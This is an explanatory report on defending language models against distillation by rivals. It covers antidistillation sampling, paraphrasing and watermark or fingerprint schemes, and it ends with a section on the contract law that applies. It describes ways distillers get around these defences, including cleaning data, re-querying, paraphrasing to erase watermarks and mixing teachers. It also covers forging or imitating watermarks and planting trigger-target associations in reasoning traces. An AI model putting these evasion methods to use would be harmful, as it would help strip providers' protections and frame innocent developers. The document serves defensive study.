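None of these figures means much unless the tester states what the distiller can do. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, by Libon and colleagues at ETH Zurich, proposes specifying the query budget $Q$, the data budget $D$, and the interface profile $P$. The interface profile covers what customers can send, what the provider does to a response before returning it, and what customers receive besides the text.

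A distiller is limited both by how many distinct prompts it has and by how many queries it can send. With 5,000 prompts and 10,000 queries, it can send each prompt twice, but with 10,000 prompts and 5,000 queries, it has to choose which prompts to send. Good prompts are hard to produce and another query is cheap, so the two limits differ, but earlier tests set both to the size of the benchmark they used. Libon and colleagues set no limit on what the distiller does on its own computers, since the provider cannot limit it.

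### The simplest distiller

Jiang tested nine defences against a distiller who uses no sophisticated methods. The teacher was Qwen3-14B and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each defence, the student trained on 10,000 responses: 3,000 to mathematics problems, 3,000 to programming problems and 4,000 to open-ended requests. Jiang then tested the student on 500 mathematics problems, 164 programming problems and 80 conversational questions. Another model graded the conversational answers out of 10.

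| Defence | Student's maths | Student's code | Student's chat | Teacher's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 0% |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 5.2% |
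| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Cut off at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Only one of the 27 student scores fell far, and most of the other differences are small enough to be due to chance. Deliberate errors hurt customers much more than the distiller. With 30% wrong answers, the teacher lost 23.5% of its mathematics score and the student lost 1.8%. A student learns from thousands of answers and can still learn well when some are wrong, as the s1 student did, but a customer relies on the one answer it receives.

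Paraphrasing failed because a student doesn't mainly learn the teacher's wording. Jiang concludes that a change that preserves an answer's correctness and meaning also preserves its value as training data. That conclusion is probably too general, since it comes from one pair of related models. Ma and colleagues' rewriting also kept the teacher's final answers accurate, yet it cut a student's score by more than half. However, they were trying to spoil the reasoning, while Jiang told the paraphraser to preserve the content.

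The one large effect is also hard to interpret. Removing the reasoning lowered the teacher's own mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%, even though deleting the working from a finished solution should leave the final answer unchanged. The procedure may often have lost the answer too. If so, the student did badly partly because it trained on damaged answers, and a provider that removed reasoning more carefully would get less protection. Jiang gives no score for the student before training, so the share of its gain that each defence removed is unknown.

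### Asking again and choosing what to learn from

Antidistillation sampling steers the teacher towards tokens that harm a small proxy student. Jiang did not test it, but Libon and colleagues did, using 5,231 GSM8K problems and the same models as Savani and colleagues (a teacher with 7 billion parameters and a student with 3 billion). They focused on five settings at which the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems.

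In the original test, the stronger of these settings left the student worse than if it had never seen the answers. When the distiller cleaned the collected text in simple ways before training, which took no extra queries, the student improved on its starting score at all five settings. At the three mildest settings, a distiller that made twice as many queries as it had prompts did almost as well as with undefended answers.

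Doubling the query budget may still give the distiller too few queries for a fair test, because honest customers also have to ask again when the defence gives them a wrong answer. Libon and colleagues suggest allowing the distiller as many queries as an honest customer would need, which they call the matched-utility budget. The more a defence harms customers, the larger this budget becomes. If every attempt had a 70% chance of being right, a customer would need an average of $1/0.7$, or about 1.4, attempts per problem, and the budget for 5,231 prompts would be about 7,500 queries. Real budgets are larger because hard problems take many attempts. With the matched budget, the student recovered nearly all its accuracy at the stronger settings.

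A further input option, which some APIs offer but Anthropic has removed from its newer models, added about 5 points to the student's score. Combined with a larger query budget, it almost cancelled the defence at all five settings.

The original test assumed a distiller who asks each question once and uses the answer unchanged. A determined distiller could ask again, but this helps only if they can tell which answers are wrong. Errors are easy to identify in answers to published mathematics problems and much harder to identify in summaries of contracts.

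Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, gave their distiller no extra queries. It adapts only by giving more weight in training to the answers that seem to help its student most. They describe the contest as a game:

$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\ \max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\ \mathbb{E}\,[v(x,y)]$$

Here $v(x,y)$ is how much a student gains from training on answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The provider chooses $\pi_{\text{rel}}$, the distribution of answers it releases, which must stay within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the teacher's normal distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ so that customers stay satisfied. The distiller chooses $\pi_{\text{eff}}$, the weighted mixture it trains on, which must stay within a distance $\rho$ of what the provider released. Both distances are Kullback–Leibler divergences. Earlier tests assumed a passive distiller, which is the case $\rho=0$.

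Against a fixed student, the provider does best to make each answer less likely in proportion to its value for training:

$$\pi_{\text{rel}}\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-\lambda v}$$

Antidistillation sampling approximates this rule with a value of $v$ based on gradients. Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper one, $v=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}-\log\pi_{\text{stu}}$, where $\pi_{\text{stu}}$ is the distribution of a small proxy student. An answer then counts as valuable if the teacher finds it much more likely than the small model does. Substituting this into the rule gives

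$$\pi_{\text{rel}}\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{stu}}^{\,\lambda}$$

The defence, called product of experts, makes the large teacher model answer a little more like the small model, which is a drawback for customers who are paying for the large one.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K with the same teacher and student as in the ETH tests.

| Defence | Teacher | Student of passive distiller | Student of adaptive distiller | Generation time |
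|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.93× |
| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.64× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the student's score by 23 points when the distiller was passive but by only 5 when it was adaptive, about as many as the teacher lost. On harder competition problems, the student scored 15% without a defence. With antidistillation sampling, it scored 9% for the passive distiller and 13% for the adaptive one. The earlier evaluations had assumed that a distiller treats every answer as equally useful. Allouah and colleagues regard their figures as a minimum for what an adaptive distiller can achieve, because theirs did not choose its prompts, ask again or rewrite anything.

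### Training that continues after distillation

A company that has distilled a model usually trains the resulting model further with reinforcement learning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested whether the damage from a defence lasts through this stage.

The main experiment used a very small student, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, and a teacher with 1.5 billion. Another used Llama-3.2 with 3 billion parameters as the student and a teacher with 7 billion. The researchers set antidistillation sampling to reduce the teacher's accuracy by 10% or 30%. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests.

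| Student's training data | 0.5B student, before RL | 0.5B student, after RL | 3B student, before RL | 3B student, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher answers | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Clean answers | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Protected, teacher loses 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Protected, teacher loses 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |

The smaller student's results fit the paper's title. The stronger defence lowered its score by more than 7 points before reinforcement learning (RL), but the difference was gone afterwards. But this student reached 40.3% with RL alone, and clean answers from the teacher added only 0.3 points, so the defence had almost nothing to protect.

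The larger student gave the opposite result. Training on clean answers added 3.6 points after reinforcement learning, while students trained on protected answers ended up 2 to 3 points below the one that had skipped distillation. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that these students may simply have had a worse teacher, and they doubt that any provider would accept a 10% loss of accuracy. That is a good argument against using the defence, but it does not show that reinforcement learning defeats it.

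Later training could plausibly repair some of the damage. In other experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, distillation increased the number of problems a student could solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made the successes more reliable. A flawed solution may be enough for the first step. If so, a student's score immediately after distillation may not predict its final score. Javaheri and colleagues note that all the earlier evaluations they know of measured students right after distillation, including one in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026.

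### Other ways to train a student

Distillers also differ in how they use the answers. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, a benchmark published by Liu and colleagues in October 2026, covers six extraction methods and ten defences. Three of the defences alter answers to spoil them for training, and the others detect suspicious queries or try to identify a copied model afterwards. Liu and colleagues tested the three on Qwen2.5-7B students that each used 1,000 queries to a Qwen2.5-72B teacher. The table gives average accuracy over six tests.

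| How the student trained | Clean answers | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly on the answers | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| On answers to questions generated during the attack | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| By learning to prefer the teacher's answers to its own | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

Antidistillation sampling lowered one student model's score by 3.5 points, and no other defence lowered any student's score by much more than 1 point. Liu and colleagues conclude that protection depends on the extraction method, so a provider cannot assume that a defence that works against one kind of training will work against another.

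That conclusion is reasonable, but the small numbers are weak evidence that the defences fail. In a separate experiment with a 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student, the student scored 60.7% after direct training with 100 queries, 61.1% with 1,000 and 60.5% with 10,000. Since using a hundred times as many unaltered answers didn't improve the score, altering the answers could hardly have lowered it. Also, five of the six tests were multiple choice, so the student could answer without writing any reasoning, which is what these defences mainly protect.

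### From small models to frontier models

All five groups tested defences against student models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. Apart from commercial models of undisclosed size, only the lifecycle benchmark used a teacher with more than 14 billion. Javaheri and colleagues lacked the resources to run reinforcement learning on models above 3 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that real distillers probably use models orders of magnitude larger.

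The general weaknesses of altering answers should also apply to frontier models. A distiller of any size can clean its data, repeat its queries, favour the best answers and continue training afterwards, and a large company can do all of this better than a university group. Customers' loss of accuracy probably matters more at the frontier too, because people pay for a leading model to get the last few points of accuracy.

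The size of the effects is much less certain. Almost all the evidence comes from mathematics with known answers, where a distiller can easily discard mistakes and score a student's attempts. Programming is similar when there are tests to run. For legal advice or a month-long research project, checking the answers may cost more than buying them. A defence that introduces subtle errors could then do more harm to the student, but also to customers, who would have the same trouble noticing the errors.

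The closest evidence on commercial systems concerns reasoning summaries. Javaheri and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers and found that, after reinforcement learning, a 3-billion-parameter student could gain about as much from material based on the summaries as from full traces. Summaries therefore look like a weak barrier for small students learning mathematics. Nobody has published a comparable test with a frontier-sized student.

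### When raising the cost is enough

Defenders can reply that altering answers is useful even if an expert distiller can get around it. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, argue this for a method that changes the style of answers to suspected distillers. The provider adjusts the teacher's internal activations to make it digress, begin with a wrong approach, use heavy jargon or think aloud, and varies the style from one request to the next. With a 12-billion-parameter teacher and students of 3 to 8 billion, this lowered the students' mathematics scores by roughly 6 to 12%. It added little to the cost of running the model, and customers whom the provider had not flagged got normal answers.

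Ngo and Chattopadhyay admit that a distiller with a capable rewriting model can undo the effect. Their method also needs a very good detector, because the students' scores fell clearly only when at least 75% of the answers were altered. At 50%, the scores were about the same as with no defence. Still, rewriting adds to the distiller's costs, and a distiller who doesn't notice the change may pay for a whole dataset before discovering it.

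Other researchers have designed defences specifically to make distillation take more queries or computation. *Caliber* (2026) adds noise to the confidence scores that some APIs return and gives a lower bound on how many queries a distiller needs to cancel the noise on any one input. The bound doesn't apply to text from a chatbot. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes an earlier scheme by Dziedzic and colleagues that makes each query require extra computation but leaves the answer unchanged.

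Whether added cost deters anyone depends on the distiller's alternatives. Suppose a distiller wants $n$ good exchanges at a price $p$, a defence multiplies the number of queries by $m$, and cleaning the answers costs $c$ in total. Distillation remains the better choice as long as

$$m\,n\,p+c<B$$

where $B$ is the cost of the next-best way to get an equally good student, such as hiring experts to write solutions or using an open-weight teacher. Take 10 million exchanges at an assumed 10 cents each, which cost $1 million without a defence. If the defence doubles the queries and cleaning costs 1 cent per answer, the total rises to $2.2 million. A distiller with a $2 million alternative will switch to it. One whose alternative costs $20 million will pay, though it will need twice as many accounts or twice as long, and the extra traffic gives the provider more chances to notice. Someone who wants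 a thousand examples will pay $220 instead of $100.

The provider's side of the calculation depends mostly on how many honest customers get altered answers. Suppose it serves 1 billion exchanges during the campaign, including the distiller's 20 million, and each costs 4 cents to generate. Suppose the defence adds 64% to generation time and 5.6 wrong answers per hundred, as product of experts did on GSM8K. Assume, too, that each extra wrong answer costs an honest customer $1.

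| | Every account | Suspected accounts only |
|---|---|---|
| Altered exchanges | 1 billion | 30 million |
| Of these, from honest customers | 980 million | 10 million |
| Extra generation cost | $25.6 million | $0.8 million |
| Harm to honest customers | $55 million | $0.6 million |
| Total | about $81 million | about $1.3 million |

If there is a one-in-four chance that the distiller would switch, protecting only suspected accounts is worthwhile when a successful copy would cost the provider more than about $5.3 million. Protecting every account is worthwhile only if the loss would exceed $320 million. A defence that only raises the distiller's costs can therefore be worth having if it is cheap to run and affects few honest customers. It is a poor choice against a distiller with a large budget and no good alternative, or one who needs only a small dataset.

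### Checking a new claim of protection

Anyone reading that a new method prevents distillation can look for the following:

- The student's score before training, after clean answers and after protected answers. If clean answers added little, the test shows little.
- What honest customers lose in accuracy, readable reasoning, speed and price, including customers the provider flags by mistake.
- The distiller's query budget, data budget and interface, and whether that interface matches the API the provider actually sells. A change to the API calls for a new test.
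- Whether the distiller could clean, select or rewrite the answers, and whether it knew that a defence was in use.
- The student's score after reinforcement learning, next to that of a student that had reinforcement learning and no distillation.
- The size and family of each model, and whether the tests went beyond mathematics.
- What it cost the distiller to recover the lost performance, compared with its next-best source of training data.

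## Proving that a model was trained on another's answers

A provider that can't prevent distillation may still want to prove that it happened. Account records can show who collected the answers but not how they were used, so the proof has to come from the student model. The best-studied approach is to mark the answers so that they leave a trace in any model trained on them. Diao and colleagues note that marking can support attribution and legal action but does not stop the copying.

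### Marking text with a secret key

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider places in a model's outputs and can later test for. A common kind, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes some tokens more likely to be chosen. Before the model picks each token, the provider's software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to select a fixed share of the vocabulary, such as a quarter. It adds a constant to the raw scores of these favoured tokens, and the model then samples as usual. The selection changes at every position and looks random to anyone without the key.

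In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) added 3 to the scores of favoured tokens, which multiplies each one's weight by about 20. If the favoured tokens together had 25% of the probability before, they now get 87%. But if the model is nearly certain of a token outside the list, as when it copies a number from the question, the favoured tokens may rise only from 0.1% to 2%. Arithmetic therefore carries a weaker mark than an essay, and strengthening the mark leads to mistakes. When Ma and colleagues applied a watermark of this kind to a 7-billion-parameter teacher, its accuracy on the GSM8K word problems fell from 88.8% to 71.2%.

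Anyone with the key can work out which tokens were favoured at each position and count them. Suppose a text has $T$ tokens, $G$ of them favoured, and the favoured share of the vocabulary is $\gamma$. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, give the usual test statistic:

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

If $\gamma$ is 25%, an unmarked text of 1,000 tokens should contain about 250 favoured tokens. If the test finds 300, $z$ is 50 divided by 13.7, or about 3.7. Unmarked text would produce a count that high about once in 7,600 tries. This probability is called the p-value, and a smaller p-value is stronger evidence of a mark.

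Google's SynthID-Text watermark draws several candidate tokens and puts them through knockout rounds. Numbers derived from a secret key decide each round. Pan and colleagues describe SynthID-Text as the first watermark used commercially, in Google's Gemini chatbots.

### What the student picks up

A student trained on marked text learns to favour the same tokens after the same words, though only slightly. Sander and colleagues call this radioactivity, a term earlier researchers had used for marked images. The same test detects it but needs far more text. If 25.5% of a student's tokens are favoured where chance would give 25%, the excess in 10,000 tokens is 50 and $z$ is about 1.2. A model not trained on marked text would reach that score about one time in eight. In a million tokens, the same half-point excess gives a $z$ of about 11.5 and a p-value below $10^{-30}$.

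Sander and colleagues used a Llama-2 chat model as the teacher to generate 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens. They trained the student, an older Llama model, on mixtures in which the watermarked share ranged from none to all of the data. If the student's weights are available, a tester can feed the teacher's watermarked text through the student and check which token the student assigns the highest probability at each position. This recreates the contexts in which the student would have learned the watermark. If the student is available only through an API, the tester has to prompt it and score its output.

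The table shows how small a share of marked data the test could detect.

| What the tester has | Student's weights available | Student available only through an API |
|---|---|---|
| The marked answers used in training | 1% marked, p below $10^{-30}$ | 1% marked, p below $10^{-10}$ |
| Only other marked answers of the same kind | 5% marked, p below $10^{-5}$ | 10% marked, p below $10^{-5}$ |

A provider that has identified a distiller's accounts and kept the answers it sent them is close to the case in the first row. It doesn't need to know which of those answers the distiller used. With 5% of the training data marked and the weights available, the p-value averaged about $10^{-6}$ even when only one in a thousand of the stored answers had been used in training. When one in ten had been used, it fell below $10^{-30}$.

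A large campaign could reach these shares. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were of average length and all went into a dataset as large as Epoch AI estimates R1's to be, they would have made up between a fifth and three-fifths of it. But Sander and colleagues trained a much smaller model on much less data, so their thresholds may not apply at that scale.

The result also depends on the subject and language of the test. Testing a student model trained on marked English text gave a p-value below $10^{-50}$ in English, but between about $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-2}$ in other languages. A provider that suspects someone of copying its model's reasoning in Korean should test in Korean.

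### Why repeated text breaks the test

The formula for $z$ treats each token as a separate draw with the same chance of being favoured. That holds for an innocent model as long as every combination of preceding tokens and next token is new, because each one gets its own random selection. It fails when the model repeats itself. If an innocent model ends 200 answers with the same phrase, and one token in that phrase happens to be favoured, that token counts 200 times and raises $z$ to about 3.5 in a sample of 10,000 tokens.

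If the tester prompts the suspect model with marked text, the model may copy phrases from it. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) warns that such copying can look like radioactivity. To avoid this, the tester can score each combination of tokens only once and skip any that already appear in the prompt.

Sander and colleagues checked how much these rules matter by testing models that had never seen watermarked text, so the p-values should have averaged 0.5. With all the rules in place, they averaged 0.42 through an API and 0.46 with access to the weights. When the researchers dropped the rule about prompts, the API average fell below $10^{-30}$, which would have been overwhelming but false evidence that the models had been trained on watermarked text.

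### Fingerprints designed for the student

A fingerprint is any feature of a model that identifies where it came from. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, tried to make the mark easier for a student to learn, so that a weaker one would be enough. They start from the same secret lists but use a small proxy model to decide how much to raise each token. If $q_t$ is the proxy's probability for token $t$, $S$ is the set of favoured tokens and $L$ is their total probability, the change to the teacher's score is proportional to

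$$\Delta_t=q_t\,\big(\mathbf{1}[t\in S]-L\big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[t\in S]$ is 1 for a favoured token and 0 for any other. The formula is a simplified version of the gradient calculation behind antidistillation sampling. It estimates how much training on $t$ would raise the student's overall preference for favoured tokens.

In the earlier counting problem, the proxy gave "plus" 60%, "Wait" 38% and "fiber" 2%. Suppose "plus" and "fiber" are favoured, so $L$ is 62%. An ordinary watermark raises both scores by the same amount. The fingerprint raises "plus" in proportion to $0.60\times0.38$, or 0.228. On the same scale, it raises "fiber" by only 0.008 and lowers "Wait" by 0.236. The fingerprint is therefore much less likely than the watermark to make the teacher write nonsense.

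For the test, Xu and colleagues average the probability $g$ that the student gives to favoured tokens over $n$ different contexts, and they prove that an innocent student's p-value is at most

$$p=\exp\!\big(-2n(g-\gamma)^2\big)$$

This bound is deliberately cautious. For an average of 25.5% over a million contexts it gives about $10^{-22}$, much weaker than the $z$-test's $10^{-30}$.

On GSM8K, at equal teacher accuracy, the fingerprint produced a p-value of 0.01 and the ordinary watermark 0.09. Neither value would justify an accusation, but both depend on how much text the tester scores. With four times as many contexts and the same excess, the bound on the p-value would fall to $10^{-8}$ for the fingerprint and about 0.00007 for the watermark.

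Xu and colleagues expect providers to mark only traffic they already suspect, so a student may train on a mix of marked and unmarked answers. They tested such mixes using marks strong enough to reduce the teacher's accuracy to 52% with the fingerprint and 47% with the ordinary watermark. Both signals weakened as the marked share fell, and at very low shares the fingerprint lost its advantage over the watermark.

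### Planting a fact in the reasoning

Ma and colleagues also used their rewriting method to plant a watermark. The rewriting model inserts a statement of the form "trigger = target" into 10% of the teacher's reasoning traces, and a student trained on these traces learns the association. The provider can then test a suspect model without counting tokens, by asking about the trigger and checking whether the model responds with the target.

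They ran 100 trials for each student, each with a random set of test questions.

| Student | Detected with 5 questions | Detected with 20 questions | False alarms with 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% |

The teacher scored 91% on GSM8K with this mark, though the rewriting model had corrected some of its errors. The ordinary watermark did badly in the same comparison. With 20 questions, it detected 88% of cases for the Qwen student and none for the Llama students, but this kind of test needs far more text than 20 answers contain. An older method that replaces words with chosen synonyms detected nearly every distilled student, but it also flagged 76% to 100% of the models that had not been trained on the teacher's answers.

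A hundred trials without a false alarm are still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The trials also varied the questions put to only a few models, so they provide little evidence of how other models that weren't trained on the provider's answers would respond. The provider can reduce this uncertainty by choosing a target that is hard to guess, such as a random six-digit code. A model that wasn't trained on the provider's answers has about one chance in a million of producing that code on a single try. But customers who read the reasoning may notice the code, and a distiller who learns the trigger can delete every trace that contains it.

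Liu and colleagues mention another mark for reasoning, *ReasMark*, but did not test it in their benchmark. Lv and colleagues published it in 2026 to attribute reasoning after distillation.

### When the mark fades

Watermark designers must choose how many preceding tokens determine which tokens the watermark favours next. Pan and colleagues trained a Llama model on 200,000 watermarked answers from the Chinese model GLM-4, then scored a million tokens of its output. When the favoured tokens depended on one preceding token, the p-value was below $10^{-2500}$. With two it was about $10^{-23}$, and with three the watermark was undetectable. SynthID-Text's watermark was undetectable with two. A student model sees each short combination of tokens often enough in training to learn it, but most longer combinations are too rare. However, short combinations also make the watermarked model favour the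 same word pairs everywhere, which can distort its writing.

Paraphrasing the answers before training weakened the mark. With one preceding token and a sample of 30,000 tokens, the p-value rose from about $10^{-78}$ to $10^{-7}$ for the ordinary watermark, and from $10^{-28}$ to 0.015 for SynthID-Text. The students' scores on a chat test also fell, by 15% and 28%. More targeted methods in the same study removed the signal completely, one of them with very little harm to the student's performance. The planted fact was more robust. Ma and colleagues could still detect it after paraphrasing and filtering, both of which made the students worse at mathematics. However, they assumed that the distiller had only one teacher and didn't know what the planted fact was.

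Mixing several teachers' answers also makes detection harder. When Pan and colleagues took half the data from a teacher with the ordinary watermark and half from one with SynthID-Text, the p-value rose from about $10^{-28}$ to $10^{-8}$ for the ordinary watermark and from $10^{-10}$ to 0.003 for SynthID-Text. Part of the rise is due to dilution, since each teacher supplied half as much data. Adding more teachers weakened detection further, while the student's performance stayed about the same. The US agencies list eighteen teachers for Moonshot's models, so a real student could easily contain several faint watermarks.

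Further training also weakens the watermark. A student trained on data that was 10% watermarked gave a p-value of about $10^{-15}$, and it still gave $10^{-8}$ after a second round of training on human-written text. If the teacher is used only as a grader, the student trains on its own text and so would probably pick up no token watermark.

Liu and colleagues got the most discouraging results when they benchmarked an ordinary radioactive watermark, Xu and colleagues' fingerprint and an older method called GINSEW on student models that had each used 1,000 queries. None of the marks survived reliably. The fingerprint often left no signal, and the watermark score was sometimes lower for students trained on marked text than for those trained on clean text.

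Differences in method help explain why these results appear to conflict with the earlier ones. Sander and colleagues used a hundred times as many answers. The benchmark's watermark used a long window of preceding tokens, which both Sander's and Pan's teams had found hard for students to learn. Training in the benchmark also changed only small add-on adapters, not all the students' weights, which had weakened the signal in Sander and colleagues' tests too. Together, the results suggest that token watermarks can expose a large campaign but may miss a small one like s1.

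### Resemblance as evidence

Without a mark, a provider has to rely on similarities between the two models' answers. A student that uses the teacher's characteristic phrases and layout may have learned them directly from the teacher, but many public training sets contain text from ChatGPT and similar models, and companies copy popular formats on purpose. A lack of similarity is also weak evidence against distillation, because Jiang's student models learned just as well from heavily paraphrased answers.

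A student model that introduces itself by the teacher's name is more striking evidence. Developers probably wouldn't choose this, so it suggests that the teacher's text got into the training data. But it doesn't show how much did, and the text could have come from the web, where transcripts of chatbots introducing themselves are common. Instructions can also change the name a model gives. If MiniMax's attempt to rename Claude Code had worked, Claude would have wrongly appeared to be the copy.

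Shared mistakes can be better evidence if they are unusual. In the counting problem, a model that forgets to add back the 99 multiples of 10 gets 301, and many unrelated models will make that mistake. If the teacher and the suspect both answer 387, with no obvious way to get there, the match is stronger evidence, although both might have learned it from the same faulty answer key.

To judge how unusual a resemblance is, the provider needs to compare the suspect with models known not to have been trained on the teacher's answers. If 20 such models all resemble the teacher less than the suspect does, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 21, or about 5%. Even 20 may be hard to find, because almost all models released since 2023 were trained on some AI-generated text. A watermark test doesn't need comparison models because its error rate comes from the random choice of the key.

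Liu and colleagues tested for resemblance more systematically, using a method called DuFFin to put 508 questions to each suspect model and measure how often its answers agreed with the teacher's. DuFFin picked out students trained by one extraction method, but it did not reliably rank students trained by two others above unrelated models.

Finding the teacher's exact words in a student's output is also weaker evidence of training than it seems. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that models sometimes complete passages that were not in their training data and often fail to reproduce text they trained on. General tests for whether a large language model trained on a particular text do little better than chance.

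### How an innocent developer could be accused

Even a sound test shows only that the teacher's text reached the student. People post chatbot answers on forums and in code repositories, and Sander and colleagues point out that workers paid to write training examples sometimes use ChatGPT. A developer could buy such examples in good faith. Watermarked text would usually make up far too little of a web-sized collection to be detected, but it could easily exceed 5% of a purchased dataset.

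If one company distils Claude and a second company distils the resulting model, the second company's model might also show a faint trace of Claude, even though that company never queried Claude.

Other false claims come from deliberate imitation. In *DITTO*, An, Park and colleagues (2025) used distillation to learn a teacher's watermark and reproduce it in another model's text. A watermark therefore doesn't prove which model wrote a text, and someone could publish imitation text for a rival's developers to collect. Liu and colleagues also list forged ownership evidence as a known risk.

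A dishonest provider could create a match without changing any text. For an innocent model, one key in a million will give a p-value of about one in a million by chance. A provider that can choose its key after seeing the suspect model could search for such a key and claim to have used it all along.

### What a court would need

The provider has to fix its watermark key before the alleged copying, to rule out the possibility that it searched for a key that happens to match the suspect model's answers. It can deposit the key with an independent party or publish a hash, a short code that commits it to one key without revealing it. It also needs records of when it used the key, on which answers, and who had access, since anyone with a leaked key could plant the watermark in other people's data.

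Separate keys can help show how the text reached the student. If a provider uses one key only for a group of suspected accounts, ordinary customers' posts on the web can't explain a match with that key, though the suspects could still have published or resold their answers. The provider also has to correct for the number of keys it tries. If it tests a model against 1,000 keys, it should expect one to match by chance at a p-value threshold of 0.001, so it has to multiply each p-value by 1,000.

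The same correction applies to the number of models tested. A provider that checks 10,000 innocent models will on average find one with a p-value of one in 10,000 or lower, so that figure is not the probability that a particular developer is innocent. At a p-value of $10^{-10}$, chance is no longer a realistic explanation. The remaining dispute is about repeated text, leaked keys and purchased data, which the p-value does not account for.

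The provider should state a false-positive rate for the whole procedure, measured on models known not to have been trained on its answers, and an expert for the other side should be able to repeat the measurement. With little extra effort, the provider can also run the test with thousands of unused watermark keys. If the suspect model scores nearly as well on those as on the real key, something other than training on the watermarked answers is producing the result. The expert also needs to know how far the model's score exceeds the level expected without such training, because a tiny trace of the teacher can produce a very small p-value if the sample is large enough.

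A suspect model is easiest to access when its developer has released the weights, as DeepSeek and Alibaba have done with many of their models. The tester can then save a copy and score it in private. Sander and colleagues needed 225,000 tokens for this, but had to generate about 1.5 million through an API, or roughly 10,000 queries. Those queries would look much like a distillation campaign to the suspect model's developer, who could block them or replace the model before the test finished. A court could prevent this by ordering the developer to preserve the disputed version and give a neutral expert access to it. The expert could also examine the training data, which would be better evidence than any watermark.

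## Using contract and computer-access law

Proof that a developer trained a model on the answers of another company's model helps in court only if the developer broke a rule. The easiest rule to invoke is the contract customers accept when they open an account. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused the three Chinese companies of violating "corporate law", but the statement it quoted alleged fraudulent accounts and a breach of Anthropic's terms. A provider can also use computer-access law, which concerns how someone got the answers rather than what they did with them.

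### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid individual users to use output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". They also forbid automated extraction of output, shared accounts, false registration details and attempts to bypass rate limits. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* and its *Services Agreement* for businesses contain the same ban on competing models, although the *Services Agreement* allows for a "Permitted Exception".

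Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Customers may not resell access without approval or help anyone else do these things, and they are responsible for all activity under their accounts. Google's terms for Gemini also forbid using it to develop competing models.

OpenAI and Anthropic transfer any rights they have in the output to the customer. The customer therefore owns the output but has promised not to use it to train competing models.

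### What a provider has to prove

To win a contract claim, a provider has to identify the customer, show that the customer had notice of the terms and agreed to them, and show how the customer broke them and what the provider lost as a result.

Notice and agreement are usually easy to prove. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) found online terms attached to all 86 tools it surveyed. US courts can treat such terms as contracts even though very few users read them. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) explains that whether they are binding depends on how the website presents them. Terms that a customer must click to accept are binding, but terms that are only posted on the site are not. A notice beside the sign-in button falls in between. Anthropic requires people to accept its terms to create an account,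 so someone who opens 25,000 accounts has agreed to the terms for each one.

Proving who the customer was is harder, and it matters because a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. When a distiller goes through a reseller, the reseller may be the only one who agreed. If the provider can find the reseller, it can sue the reseller for unauthorised resale. To win against the distiller, it has to show that the distiller and reseller acted together or that the distiller knowingly got the reseller to break its contract, which US state law calls tortious interference. In *License to Distill*, the investment firm Variant, which sees distillation as a counterweight to the leading laboratories, expects this to be difficult.

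A user who accepts the terms under a false name is still bound by them, but the provider has to prove who that user was. Metadata linking an account to a DeepSeek researcher would help, though DeepSeek could reply that the researcher was acting alone. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* points out that spreading queries over many accounts and intermediaries makes both responsibility and harm harder to prove.

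Account records may be enough to prove a false registration or unauthorised resale. To prove a breach of the no-training clause, the provider also needs evidence from the student model or its training records.

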